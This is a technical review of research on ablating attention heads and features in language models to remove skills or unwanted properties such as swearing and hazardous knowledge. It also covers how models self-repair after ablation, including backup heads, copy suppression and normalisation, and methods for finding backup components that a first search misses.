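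Ablating the mathematics heads in Qwen 2.5 7B gave the clearest result, lowering its GSM8K score by 60.5 points and its general benchmark score by 1.0. Ablating the coding heads cost the Qwen models more than nine tenths of their coding score, but the Llama models lost only about a fifth of theirs (11.7 points in the 8B model). The quick search may have missed some coding heads in Llama, but that would explain only part of the difference, because ablating the heads found by the full greedy search on the 8B model lowered its coding score by no more than 20 points.

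The quick search missed more for rhyming. The greedy search found five heads in Llama 3.1 8B whose removal lowered the rhyming score by 59.3 points, almost to zero, while removing the heads found in a typical run of the quick search lowered it by 18.3. A skill that survives the removal of five heads may therefore depend on five others.

Bair and colleagues' results don't consistently support their conclusion that skills are more localised in larger models. They based it on the fact that larger models tended to lose more points after ablation, but those models often had higher scores to lose. Among the Llama models, the share of the mathematics score lost fell with size, from 69 per cent to 62 and then 52. The share of the rhyming score lost also fell, from 79 per cent in the smallest model to 28 per cent in the largest.

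Removing the heads found with one test usually affected other tests of the same skill. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the heads found with GSM8K lowered accuracy on plain sums by 60.2 points. Two heads caused most of the damage on GSM8K. Nikankin and colleagues had found in 2024 that one of these attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. Without them, the model may have been unable to fetch the numbers it needed, which would affect any problem that involves calculation.

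In Llama 3.2 1B, however, removing the heads found with GSM8K lowered accuracy on plain sums by only 2 points. These heads must support something else that the word problems require, so calling them mathematics heads would be misleading.

### Swearing as an unwanted property

Of the four skills, swearing is the closest to something a developer might want to remove. Bair and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that ask for swear words, including requests for words to filter out of blog comments and for words a novelist could use. They then counted the words in the answers that appeared on a list of profanities.

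In Llama 3.1 8B, removing five heads cut the count by 80 per cent and lowered scores on general benchmarks by only 0.5 points. One head accounted for most of the reduction, and in one run removing it alone cut the count by 82 per cent. This is the best example in these experiments of removing an unwanted behaviour with little measured damage to general performance.

But the ablated models still produced, on average, at least a fifth as many swear words as the intact ones, and Qwen 2.5 3B produced more than three quarters as many. Results also varied widely between runs. In Qwen 2.5 14B, the average reduction was 33 per cent, with a standard deviation of 30. The final test used all 12 prompts, including six that had guided the search, so it probably overstates how well the ablation works on new prompts.

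All 12 prompts request swear words directly, so they don't test whether the model swears without being asked. The count also treats a polite refusal, a list of words censored with asterisks and an incoherent answer as equally successful. A developer would need to read the answers to know which of these the ablation produced.

Swearing also violates the additivity assumption. Ablating the most important head alone cut the swearing count by 82 per cent, but ablating it together with the four runners-up from a one-at-a-time search cut the count by only 60 per cent. Each of the four had seemed to support swearing when it was the only head removed, yet removing them along with the top head apparently restored some of it. With so few prompts, part of this difference may be noise. Still, removing more heads that seem to support an unwanted behaviour does not always reduce it further.

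### Heads that several skills share

The search sometimes returned heads whose removal damaged many skills. Bair and colleagues called these universal heads and found them in every model except Qwen 2.5 3B, always in the first two layers. Head labels give the layer and then the head, both counted from zero, so L1H29 is head 29 in the second layer.

Without attention head L1H29, Llama 3.1 8B scored zero on plain sums and on both coding tests, and about 1 per cent on GSM8K. It often repeated one sentence of its reasoning on word problems, and it answered every MBPP problem with the same prime-checking function. Its rhyming and swearing scores hardly changed, so an ablation can severely damage useful skills without removing an unwanted behaviour such as swearing.

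The researchers removed universal heads from their lists before measuring collateral damage. This makes sense for finding specialised heads, but the low damage figures therefore describe sets that already excluded the heads whose ablation does the most harm. A developer could use the same filter, but only for abilities covered by the tests. The filter also doesn't help if a universal head carries the unwanted property.

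Random ablation can easily miss such heads. Llama 3.1 8B has three of them, so a random set of five heads has about a 1.5 per cent chance of including one. The average damage from a few random sets will therefore look mild, even though an occasional set would severely damage the model.

Hazardous knowledge was much harder to localise. Bair and colleagues used WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone carry out biological, chemical or computer attacks. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the five heads found for each subject lowered the score from 72.5 to 72.0 per cent in biology, from 53.2 to 50.0 in chemistry, and from 45.9 to 43.3 in cybersecurity. The knowledge may be spread over many heads, or it may lie mainly in the MLP blocks, which the search did not cover.

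The smaller models seemed easier to target. Removing a single head, L0H14, from Llama 3.2 3B lowered its scores on all three WMDP subjects to about 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. It also lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, from 60.4 to 23.7 per cent. Mathematics and coding scores changed by no more than about 2 points. Removing one head from Llama 3.2 1B had the same effect.

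Bair and colleagues suspected that the heads handle the format of the questions, although the result looks like entanglement between hazardous and ordinary knowledge. Their ARC Challenge results support this suspicion. That benchmark also consists of multiple-choice questions that require knowledge of science, yet the 3B model's score on it rose by 0.4 points without L0H14.

One likely explanation is that standard testing software usually scores the answer letter on MMLU and WMDP but compares the probabilities of the full answers on ARC. This could also explain the reverse result in the 8B model, where removing L1H31, one of the universal heads, lowered ARC by 32.8 points and left MMLU and WMDP almost unchanged. If the heads in the smaller models only connect answers with letters, the hazardous knowledge is probably still there, and someone could retrieve it by asking an ordinary question.

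### What the general score leaves out

The general score is the average of the scores on HellaSwag, ARC Challenge, MMLU and BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions). Removing the five mathematics heads from Llama 3.1 8B did little collateral damage on these tests. It lowered the average by 1.0 points, compared with about 1.1 points for removing five random heads.

None of the four tests requires a written solution, however. In the pruning experiments, written mathematics often deteriorated while multiple-choice scores were still high, so a small change in this average is weak evidence about harder work. Removing the swearing heads could lower scores on long programming tasks or competition mathematics by much more than the 0.5 points measured here.

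Averaging also hides uneven losses. In Qwen 2.5 7B, removing the coding heads lowered the general score by 3.7 points, but HellaSwag fell by 9.1. Removing the rhyming heads lowered the general score by 3.6 points and HellaSwag by 9.9. MMLU fell by less than 2 points in both cases.

The detailed results in the appendices don't report how removing one skill's heads affected the other skills, which would be the most useful comparison. They don't show, for example, whether removing the swearing heads harmed mathematics or whether removing the mathematics heads harmed coding. The lists of heads suggest that some effect is likely, because some skills share a head. In Llama 3.1 8B, the greedy search chose the same first-layer head for both mathematics and rhyming, and in Qwen 2.5 7B, the quick search also chose a single first-layer head for both skills.

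Cross-skill tests also matter because an ablation can help one ability while harming another. In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026), Nguyen, Bair and Kolter looked for up to three heads whose removal improves a skill. They tested each head separately, kept the ten best candidates and tried every combination of up to three. Accuracy on questions not used in the search rose in all 12 pairings of three models and four tasks. The largest gain was on plain sums in SmolLM3, from 70.4 to 83.5 per cent. The other gains ranged from 1.3 to 6.3 points.

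They then proved that ordinary training can produce such heads, using a simplified network with three heads and two tasks. The first task requires the network to ignore an input, and the second requires it to multiply the same input by a. Because the network has to treat the input the same way in both tasks, training settles on multiplying it by a/2, which gives an error of a²/4 on each. Training also concentrates the input's effect in one head. With probability 4/9, that head carries nothing else that the tasks need. In that case, removing the head lowers the first task's error to zero and raises the second's to a².

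Nguyen, Bair and Kolter did not measure whether achieving their gains in language models weakened other abilities, and they did not claim that the same mechanism explains those gains.

### Gates, feature modules and low-rank edits

Three other designs show how much the answer depends on what researchers remove and how they choose it. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) attached an adjustable gate to every attention head and trained only the gates, so that the model predicted the right answers as well as possible. They trained the gates twice, once with a slight pressure to open and once with a slight pressure to close. A head helps the task if its gate stays open both times and interferes if its gate stays closed both times. If the gate follows the pressure, the head is irrelevant.

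In four Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters, 52.6 per cent of heads helped with mathematics, compared with 25.6 per cent for grammar and 27.4 per cent for common sense. These figures are compatible with the handful of heads that Bair and colleagues found, because a skill can use hundreds of heads and still depend especially on two or three. When Bair and colleagues kept only the heads they had found, the models performed poorly.

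Nam and colleagues repeated the training ten times from different starting points. For grammar, at most 1.5 per cent of heads helped every time, but around 70 per cent helped at least once, so many different sets of heads were evidently sufficient. For mathematics, between 18 and 38 per cent of heads helped every time, depending on the model. If the unwanted property resembles grammar and the kept ability resembles mathematics, redundancy will preserve the unwanted property rather than the kept ability. However, the mathematics data required long written solutions, so the contrast may reflect the variety of work involved as well as its difficulty.

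Nam and colleagues also trained gates to remove one ability while keeping a closely related one. A model can learn a task such as forming plurals either from examples in the prompt or from an instruction. They trained the gates on five tasks and tested them on a sixth. When the sixth task was forming plurals, removing the ability to follow instructions lowered accuracy with instructions from 98 to 0 per cent and accuracy with examples from 98 to 92 per cent. Removing the ability to learn from examples lowered accuracy with examples from 98 to 0 per cent and accuracy with instructions from 98 to 21 per cent. The damage to the remaining ability can evidently depend on which one is removed.

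Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, ablated groups of features instead of heads. They ran prompts through Gemma 2 2B and linked features in neighbouring layers whose activity rose and fell together, calling each linked group a module. They then ablated the modules for one task and tested the model on that task's other questions and on two other tasks. Before ablation, the model answered every question correctly.

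| Modules removed | Country facts (%) | Translation (%) | Verb changes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 100 | 93 | 100 |
| Translation | 100 | 83 | 100 |
| Verb changes | 73 | 64 | 63 |

Removing the modules for countries and translation did little damage to other tasks, but removing those for changing verbs, such as putting them in the past tense, lowered scores on questions about capitals, currencies and languages by 27 points. These questions are easy for the model, so it may be damaged even where it scored perfectly.

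In *SCALPEL* (2026), Fu, Duan and Cai trained a small change to the weights throughout Llama 3.2 1B instead of removing whole components, which makes their method closer to unlearning than to ablation. The training made right and wrong answers to the target task equally likely and penalized changes to how the model processes ordinary text. The change to the weights is low-rank, meaning it can alter each weight matrix in only a few directions, here two.

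Knocking out the heads behind a skill lowered accuracy on the target task from 67.5 to 41.6 per cent on average across 24 tasks, and lowered a score covering all 24 from 49.7 to 47.2. Collateral damage varied widely. Targeting mathematics cut its accuracy from 100 to 0 per cent while the overall score rose by 1.9 points, but targeting common sense cut its accuracy by less than half and lowered the overall score by 11.8 points. Targeting language generation raised perplexity on ordinary text from 11 to 51. Fu and colleagues suggested that such broad abilities rely on components that many tasks share. The overall score can also hide narrow damage, since a 24-point loss on one task lowers it by only one point.

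None of these studies varies difficulty within an ability that the model should keep. Nam and colleagues compare different tasks, and Deng and colleagues use only questions that the intact model answers perfectly. Fu and colleagues do not grade their questions by difficulty, and many are as simple as asking what bees make.

The results for universal heads allow a rough comparison by difficulty, because plain sums are easier than the word problems in GSM8K. Removing one such head from Llama 3.2 1B lowered the score by 1.1 points on sums and 19.2 on GSM8K. Removing another from Llama 3.2 3B lowered it by 32.5 points on sums and 22.1 on GSM8K, so the drop was not always larger on the harder test. A proper test would remove the swearing heads and then measure accuracy on mathematics problems of increasing difficulty, all in the same format.

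## Self-repair after a component is removed

Self-repair can partly restore behaviour lost to an ablation, whether that behaviour was wanted or unwanted. It happens within a single run and doesn't change the weights, unlike recovery through further training.

### Completing a sentence with the right name

The first known example of self-repair came from the name-completion task that Li and Janson later used to compare replacement values. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once.

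The measure of performance was the model's score, or logit, for the right name minus its logit for the wrong one. The model converts logits into probabilities, and a difference of 1 makes the higher-scoring name about 2.7 times as likely as the other. The average difference was 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3 per cent of the time.

Wang and colleagues traced most of this ability to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which work in three steps. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Four later heads pass this information on, which turns the attention of three name-mover heads away from John. The name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it into the prediction. Two other heads lower the score of the name they attend to.

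The researchers then mean-ablated all three name movers at once. The score difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads now supplied the name. The researchers called the eight of these heads with the largest effect backup name movers. In the intact model, four of the eight resembled name movers, two copied both names equally and two mainly copied the wrong name. A component can therefore serve as a backup even if it does something different in the intact model.

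A developer trying to remove this ability could have found the three heads that supply most of the answer and ablated them with almost no effect on the ability. Wang and colleagues found the backups only by searching the model again after the ablation. Later researchers developed this idea into systematic searches for dormant backups. Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

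### Direct effect, total effect and the Hydra effect

A component's direct effect is what its own output adds to the final score when every other component's output stays fixed. Researchers can calculate it because the residual stream is a sum. The total effect is the change in the score when they remove the component and let later components respond. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since later components may also use the missing output.

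*The Hydra Effect* reported the opposite for most layers and prompts. The paper studied a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model, on 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". The researchers resample-ablated one whole attention or MLP layer at a time, using values from 15 other prompts, and recalculated the direct effect of every later layer.

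After the researchers removed an important attention layer, one later attention layer increased its direct effect, while the others hardly changed. In one example, layer 20 compensated for the loss of layer 18. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the monster in Greek myth that grew new heads to replace the ones it lost. The late MLP layers, which lower the score of the most likely answer in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation.

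In the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. The response was roughly proportional to the loss. MLP layers supplied more of the response when the ablation was deeper in the network, and almost all of it when layer 23 of 32 was ablated. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be necessary for self-repair, although it may have contributed to the backups in GPT-2 small.

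The two changes imply different things about the intact network, as a simplified version of the paper's example shows. Suppose a component adds 2 to the answer's score. If a later component always subtracts whatever the first one adds, the pair contributes 0 with or without the first component. If the later component instead adds nothing while the first is active and 2 once it is gone, the pair contributes 2 either way. Removing the first component leaves the score unchanged in both cases, but the network has a spare source of the answer only in the second.

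### Repair in ordinary text

Because whole layers are large targets and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text, Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, resample-ablated individual heads in several model families and tested the models on a broad sample of training text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct word's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If ablation removes a head's direct contribution of 0.5 logits but the score falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3 logits.

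Many heads in later layers showed self-repair. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the right word became more likely after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single mechanism was unlikely to explain all of this.

Part of the repair comes from normalisation rather than from any component. Before a transformer converts the residual stream into scores, it divides the stream by a number proportional to the stream's overall size. Removing a head whose output points in the same direction as the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so the divisor shrinks and the other components' contributions to the scores grow slightly. In Pythia-1B, this caused self-repair even when the removed head was in the last layer, where no later head or neuron could have responded.

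Suppose the right word had a score of 15 before the removal, and the removed head supplied 0.5 of it. If the smaller divisor raises all remaining scores by 2 per cent, the remaining 14.5 becomes 14.79, so the score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5.

Across many layers, normalisation made up for around 30 per cent of a removed head's direct effect on average, though Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication. Normalisation multiplies all the scores by nearly the same factor, so this repair restores the model's confidence but rarely changes which word scores highest. The repair is a by-product of the arithmetic and protects unwanted predictions as well as wanted ones.

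Rushing and Nanda also traced the weaker suppression in late MLP layers to individual neurons. They examined the words that a head contributed to most. For one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the final layer, made up for at least 10 per cent of the head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases. Such neurons often lowered the right word's score less after the ablation than before it.

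The neurons that contributed most to the repair varied with the text. In one experiment on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten contributors on more than 16 per cent of the words examined. A developer therefore could not prevent the repair by removing the same few neurons every time.

### A head that suppresses copied words

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explained one form of suppression in *Copy Suppression* by studying L10H7, one of the two heads that lower the right name's score in GPT-2 small. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because that word has already appeared. L10H7 detects this prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues estimate that this mechanism, called copy suppression, accounts for 76.9 per cent of the head's effect on ordinary text.

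In the name task, the head lowers the score of the right answer because it suppresses words that earlier components have copied from the text, and here the copied word is correct.

Ablating the name movers weakened the prediction of "Mary", so L10H7 and a similar head, L11H10, had less to suppress. Their reduced suppression accounted for 39 per cent of the self-repair. Backup heads also contributed, by a different mechanism.

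| Type of head | While the name movers predict "Mary" | After their removal |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing | Attends to "Mary" more and lowers its score | Attends to it less and lowers its score less |
| Backup | Attends to "Mary" less | Attends to it more and raises its score |

The two suppressing heads can also compensate for each other. If L10H7 is removed, the copied word remains likely, so L11H10 suppresses it more. Self-repair can therefore preserve an inhibition as well as an ability, which matters when the ablation is meant to remove an inhibition, such as a tendency to withhold correct answers.

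### A response in proportion to the missing signal

In October 2026, Ahmad and colleagues proposed that much apparent self-repair follows one rule: some components already counteract a signal in the intact network, and they stop when the signal is removed, without needing any mechanism to detect the damage.

The researchers tested this on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judged whether factual statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53 to 57 per cent of the total effect on the verdict. They set the signal in these neurons to several values on a dose scale, from +1 (intact) to −1 (reversed) and beyond.

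At each dose, they measured the contribution of 81 later directions, most of them single neurons. They had chosen these directions because their output raises or lowers words to do with truth or falsity. To measure a contribution, they replaced the direction's activity with its value on a matching statement of the opposite truth value, then recorded how far the score margin for the right verdict fell. A negative contribution means that the direction had been working against the right verdict. The results led them to this law:

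E(dose) = own + gain × dose

E is the direction's contribution, "own" is the value of E when the signal is absent, and the gain measures how strongly E depends on the signal. For one neuron in Mistral-7B, own is −0.393 logits and the gain is −0.398.

| State of the signal | Dose | Neuron's contribution (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | +1 | −0.79 |
| Half strength | +0.5 | −0.59 |
| Absent | 0 | −0.39 |
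| Reversed | −1 | About 0 |

Removing the signal therefore restores 0.40 logits of the margin, even though the neuron's rule does not change. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction with a negative gain a counterweight and one with a positive gain a relay. A relay passes the signal on, so its contribution falls when the signal weakens.

They report that 68 of the 81 directions followed the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. The count is based on a test of whether the gain differed reliably from zero. To test whether the response was a straight line, they fitted lines to three doses and predicted the results at two others. The predictions explained between 65 and 91 per cent of the variance, depending on the model. Interpolating between neighbouring measurements predicted the results better, so the responses curve slightly. They level off past full reversal, at doses below −1.

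Normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the changes the researchers checked. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's much larger figure, because replacing a signal with its opposite does not necessarily shrink the residual stream the way deleting it does.

The main evidence for the law comes from one task with a one-word answer and from directions chosen for their vocabulary, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may differ elsewhere. Ahmad and colleagues also tested the name task in GPT-2 small by changing the signal in two name movers. Seven of the ten later heads in the known circuit followed the law, all as counterweights. L10H7 had the largest gain in magnitude, at −0.89, compared with −0.13 for the next head.

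A component can have a negative gain without having lowered the answer's score before the ablation. Another neuron in Mistral-7B has an own value of 0.095 and a gain of −0.093. It contributes only 0.002 logits in the intact network and 0.095 once the signal is gone, which is how a backup component behaves. The law fits this neuron as well as the earlier one, but the earlier neuron stops lowering the score after the ablation, while this one starts raising it. Under the law, the response is gradual, with no threshold at which the neuron switches on. Ahmad and colleagues do not rule out components that switch on only after an ablation.

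These results also suggest a problem with ablating everything that resembles an unwanted property. All 81 directions write words about truth or falsity, but many oppose the model's verdict. Ablating the directions along with the neurons that produce the verdict would remove opposition as well as support, so any of the behaviour that survived could become stronger.

### Adding up the repair

A month later, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much each kind of response contributes. They zero-ablated heads that retrieve the right name in the name-completion task and divided the result into five quantities:

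harm = lost contribution − released suppression − backup response − normalisation change

Harm is the fall in the score difference between the two names. The lost contribution is the combined direct effect of the removed heads. Released suppression is how much less the copy-suppressing heads lower the correct name's score after the removal. The backup response is the net change in the direct effects of all other heads and MLP layers. The normalisation change covers the final rescaling.

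When ten heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, total repair was 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.32 came from released suppression, 0.51 from the backup response, and the remaining 0.14 from normalisation. If the ten heads had, hypothetically, contributed 1.5 logits, the harm would have been 1.5 − 0.97 = 0.53 logits.

In the intact model, the suppressing heads lowered the score difference by 0.41 logits, so the ablation had already released more than three quarters of their suppression. Once all of it is released, further repair must come from other sources. With twenty or more heads removed, the backup response was at least twice as large as the released suppression.

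The equation holds by definition, so it shows where the repair occurs but not why. The "backup response" also includes cases where a late neuron simply stops lowering the right name's score, so the 0.51 logits cannot be read as a measure of how much other components actively took over.

### Less repair in larger models

Gupta and colleagues then compared six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. Removing the same number of heads causes different losses in different models, so they estimated how much harm remained after a fixed loss of 0.5 logits. Pythia-410M recovered the full loss and ended about 0.05 logits above its intact score. In Pythia-12B, about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits remained lost.

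They repeated the comparison on new sentences, with ablations that removed roughly 0.8 logits from each model. The table gives the results in logits, and negative harm means the score difference rose.

| Model | Lost contribution | Released suppression | Backup response | Normalisation change | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.161 | 0.120 | −0.067 |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.021 | 0.045 | −0.226 |
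| 1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.752 | 0.028 | −0.027 |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.180 | 0.065 | 0.476 |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.153 | 0.009 | 0.561 |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.144 | 0.049 | 0.581 |

The drop in recovery with model size is closer to a step than a steady decline. The three smaller models recovered the whole loss, while between 54 and 68 per cent of it remained in the three larger ones. Among the smaller models, the 410M model recovered mainly through released suppression, and the 1B and 1.4B models almost entirely through the backup response. There was only one model of each size, so some of these differences may come from chance in training.

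The larger models still had their backup heads. Gupta and colleagues repeated the ablation while holding the most responsive heads at their intact output so that these heads could not compensate, and harm in the 12B model rose from 0.58 to 0.88 logits. When the researchers also held the suppressing heads fixed, harm reached 1.02 logits, more than the removed heads had contributed. The net backup response in large models may be small because many heads change in opposite directions and partly cancel each other out, but the researchers have not tested this.

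In the 1B model, a single backup head supplied at least 90 per cent of the positive response from other heads. Preventing it from responding raised the harm only from −0.23 to −0.13, but also holding the suppressing heads fixed raised it to 0.82. Apparently, without the backup head the right name became less likely, so the suppressing heads suppressed it less, which made up for the loss. Blocking only one of these mechanisms can therefore make it look less important than it is, because the other compensates.

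Repair is weaker in larger models partly because they have less suppression to release. The suppressing heads lowered the score difference by about 1.1 logits in the intact 410M model and 0.2 in the 12B model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that small models first favour the right name too strongly and then correct this in later layers. In the four smaller models, the preference for the right name over the wrong one peaked before the last layer. But the peak disappeared when the researchers compared the right name with the average of all other words, so this explanation is tentative.

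The researchers also checked OPT, a family of models from Meta. At a loss of 0.5 logits, released suppression offset a smaller share of the loss in each larger model, and in the largest model, which has 6.7 billion parameters, suppression increased slightly. This check did not measure the final harm. In another check that did, the researchers stored the heads' weights with 4 bits of precision instead of removing the heads. The share of the lost contribution that remained as harm was 41 per cent in OPT-125M and 98 per cent in OPT-6.7B. In Pythia, it rose from 55 per cent in the smallest model to 91 per cent in the largest, with some variation in between.

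Gupta and colleagues divided the repair in Llama 3.1 8B into the same parts and again found that it offset some of the loss. They tested only one Llama model, so the result is evidence that self-repair occurs in another model family, but not evidence about how model size affects it.

Self-repair was much less reliable after broad ablations. When the researchers removed a random half of the eligible heads from the Pythia models, repair varied around zero and showed no consistent trend with model size. An ablation this broad can remove the heads that would have compensated for the loss. A targeted ablation with a loose threshold may do the same, so self-repair after a small ablation is a poor predictor of what will survive a large one.

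Bair and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger Llama models lost a smaller share of their mathematics score after five heads were removed. But they did not equalise the contribution of the removed heads across models, and mathematics may depend on different kinds of repair.

### Takeover, released opposition or both

The evidence supports both accounts. L10H7 is a clear case of released opposition, because it suppresses copied words in ordinary text and has less to suppress after an ablation. The backup name movers are the best case for takeover, because they start to copy the right name when the name movers are removed. The dose law fits most of the tested heads in both groups, so it describes how the response grows but doesn't show which kind it is.

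Rushing and Nanda's iterative inference hypothesis is a possible explanation for why other heads take over when one is removed. Under this hypothesis, each layer improves on a running guess, and several heads can do the same job. The first head to do it also removes the cue that would have activated the rest. When they gave the backup heads the input that the name movers normally receive, the backup heads copied names. But their informal observations suggest that some basic types of head show no self-repair, so the hypothesis probably covers only some tasks.

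A developer trying to remove an unwanted property needs to know whether a component that changed after the first ablation now supports the property or only suppresses it less. If it is a backup head that now supports the property, the developer can ablate it too. Ablating a head that only suppresses the property less would not help, and could strengthen the property by removing whatever suppression remained.

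All of these controlled tasks are simple ones in which the models complete a name or a fact, or judge a short statement. The intact Pythia models chose the right name on at least 99 per cent of sentences, and in the 12B model the average score difference was 4.32 logits. A harm of 0.38 would reduce that to 3.94, so the model would usually still choose the right name even without self-repair.

Gupta and colleagues varied model size but not task difficulty. On a harder question with a margin of only 0.3 logits, the same drop of 0.38 would make the 12B model choose the wrong answer, while the 410M model's full recovery would preserve the right one. Whether self-repair is as strong on harder questions remains untested.

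## How to find backup components that a first search missed

When an unwanted property survives an ablation, a backup component may have taken over. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that scoring components one at a time in the intact network can fail to distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant component. They instead remove the known components first, then look for others that have started to matter.

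### Why the intact network can hide a backup

The proof uses a toy network in which A and B work as in the first section's example, with B contributing only when A is missing. A third component, N, does nothing. Each component has the value 1 when it is present and 0 when it is ablated, and the score for the answer is

a + (1 − a)b

While a is 1, the score is 1 whatever the value of b, so ablating B changes nothing and the gradient for b, which is 1 − a, is zero. The same is true of N, which doesn't appear in the formula. B and N also have the same activity, so a search that uses only activity, gradients and ablation effects must rank them equally.

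With A removed, the score is b. The network still gives the answer. Ablating B now lowers the score from 1 to 0, while ablating N leaves it at 1.

Real backups are usually less dormant than B, but searches of the intact network still score them too low. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), pruning GPT-2 small for the name-completion task kept all three name-mover heads but dropped three of the eight backups.

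### Measuring every candidate twice

Conditional co-ablation starts from a known set of components, such as the three name movers, and has four steps:

1. Ablate each remaining component by itself and record how the model's output changes.
2. Ablate the whole known set and take the resulting output as the new starting point.
3. With the known set still ablated, ablate each remaining component again and record the further change.
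4. Rank the components by how much their effect grew between steps 1 and 3.

For a component u and a known set S, the score is

score(u) = M(z_S − z_{S+u}) − M(z − z_u)

Here z is the list of the model's logits for every possible next word, and the subscripts show what has been ablated. M measures the size of a change v in those logits:

M(v) = Σ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)², averaged over the prompts

The weight pᵢ is the intact model's probability for word i, and v̄ is the average change under the same weights. If every logit falls by 2, M is 0, because the probabilities stay the same. If there are two equally likely words and only one word's logit falls by 2, M is 1. The method can be used without the right answer, since M covers the whole vocabulary.

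The subtraction removes components that matter equally in both states. It also means that a component whose effect shrinks gets a negative score.

Each candidate requires two evaluations, and the intact model and the model without S require one each, so N candidates require 2N + 2 evaluations. The 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small require 284. Scoring all 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B on 48 prompts took six minutes on one GPU.

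Ablating the known set all at once can reveal backups that pairwise tests miss. Suppose any one of three components, P, Q and U, is enough to produce an answer. Ablating U with either P or Q does nothing, because the other remains. Ablating U has an effect only when both P and Q are ablated too. More generally, by Gong and colleagues' second proposition, the change in a component's effect on the logits when the known set is ablated equals the sum of all its interactions with members of that set, whether they involve two components, three or more. An interaction is the part of a joint ablation's effect that smaller ablations don't account for.

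### The test on GPT-2 small

Name completion in GPT-2 small is a good test because Wang and colleagues had already identified its backup heads. Gong and colleagues compared the loss from ablating heads together to the sum of the losses from ablating them separately. On their prompts, the intact model favored the right name by an average of 2.57 logits.

| Heads ablated | Separate losses added up (logits) | Loss when ablated together (logits) |
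|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Neither group seems important when ablated alone, but ablating both did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate losses predict. About half of the margin remained after both were ablated, and the model still answered 71 per cent of the prompts correctly. If name completion were the unwanted property, removing every documented name mover and backup would have weakened but not eliminated it.

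Gong and colleagues scored each search by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is chance. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941. The best standard method for scoring heads in the intact model, a gradient method, scored 0.665, and ablating heads one at a time scored 0.603. Measuring effects only after removing the name movers scored 0.758, so much of the advantage came from comparing effects before and after the removal. A gradient method that made the same comparison scored 0.938. It needs only about 50 passes through this model, but the user has to specify the right answer.

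Because the ranking includes 133 other heads, some of them can rank above backups even with a score of 0.941. The top eight heads included four of the eight backups, and the top 20 included about six. Dividing the two effects instead of subtracting them put all eight backups in the top 20.

Ranking the intact model's heads by how closely their activity tracked that of the name movers scored 0.93, so the figure of 0.665 also understates how well a search can do without ablation. This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only searches that examine each head by itself. A correlational search can evidently find some backups that causal scores miss.

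Wang and colleagues found the backups by ablating the name movers, so the test partly compares similar methods. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second reference list without ablating any heads. It contained five heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little in the intact model. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this list, while ablating heads one at a time scored 0.444.

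### Checking that the backups belong to the removed heads

Any damage to a model might make some other heads more important. To test this, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in how much their removal hurt the task, and in how far it shifted the model's output. When they used these sets as the known set in place of the name movers, the backup score fell to an average of 0.40, slightly worse than chance. Evidently, which backups appear depends on which heads are removed, not only on how much damage the removal does.

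The known set can be incomplete. Starting from only one of the three name movers still gave a score of 0.94. But adding one unrelated head to all three lowered the score to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74.

A ranking cannot show that the heads repair anything, so the researchers also tested the effect of freezing them. They ablated the name movers while holding the eight top-ranked heads at their intact-model outputs, which prevented those heads from responding. The margin fell by a further 0.90 logits, compared with 0.57 for freezing the eight documented backups and 0.27 for freezing random heads, though the result for random heads varied widely.

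A larger drop in this test does not mean a better list of backups. Freezing the eight heads whose activity best tracked the name movers caused a drop of 1.97 logits, although only three of them were documented backups. Later components also react to the frozen heads, so the drop can exceed the amount the backups had repaired. When Gupta and colleagues froze the backups in Pythia-2.8B at their outputs from the intact model, the drop from removing heads rose from 0.48 to 1.32 logits, more than the 0.89 those heads had contributed.

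The results on other tasks and models are weaker. Gong and colleagues froze heads one at a time in 12 tests, using three forms of prompt for each of four groups of removed heads. In 11 of the tests, the score correlated positively with the repair each head carried, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

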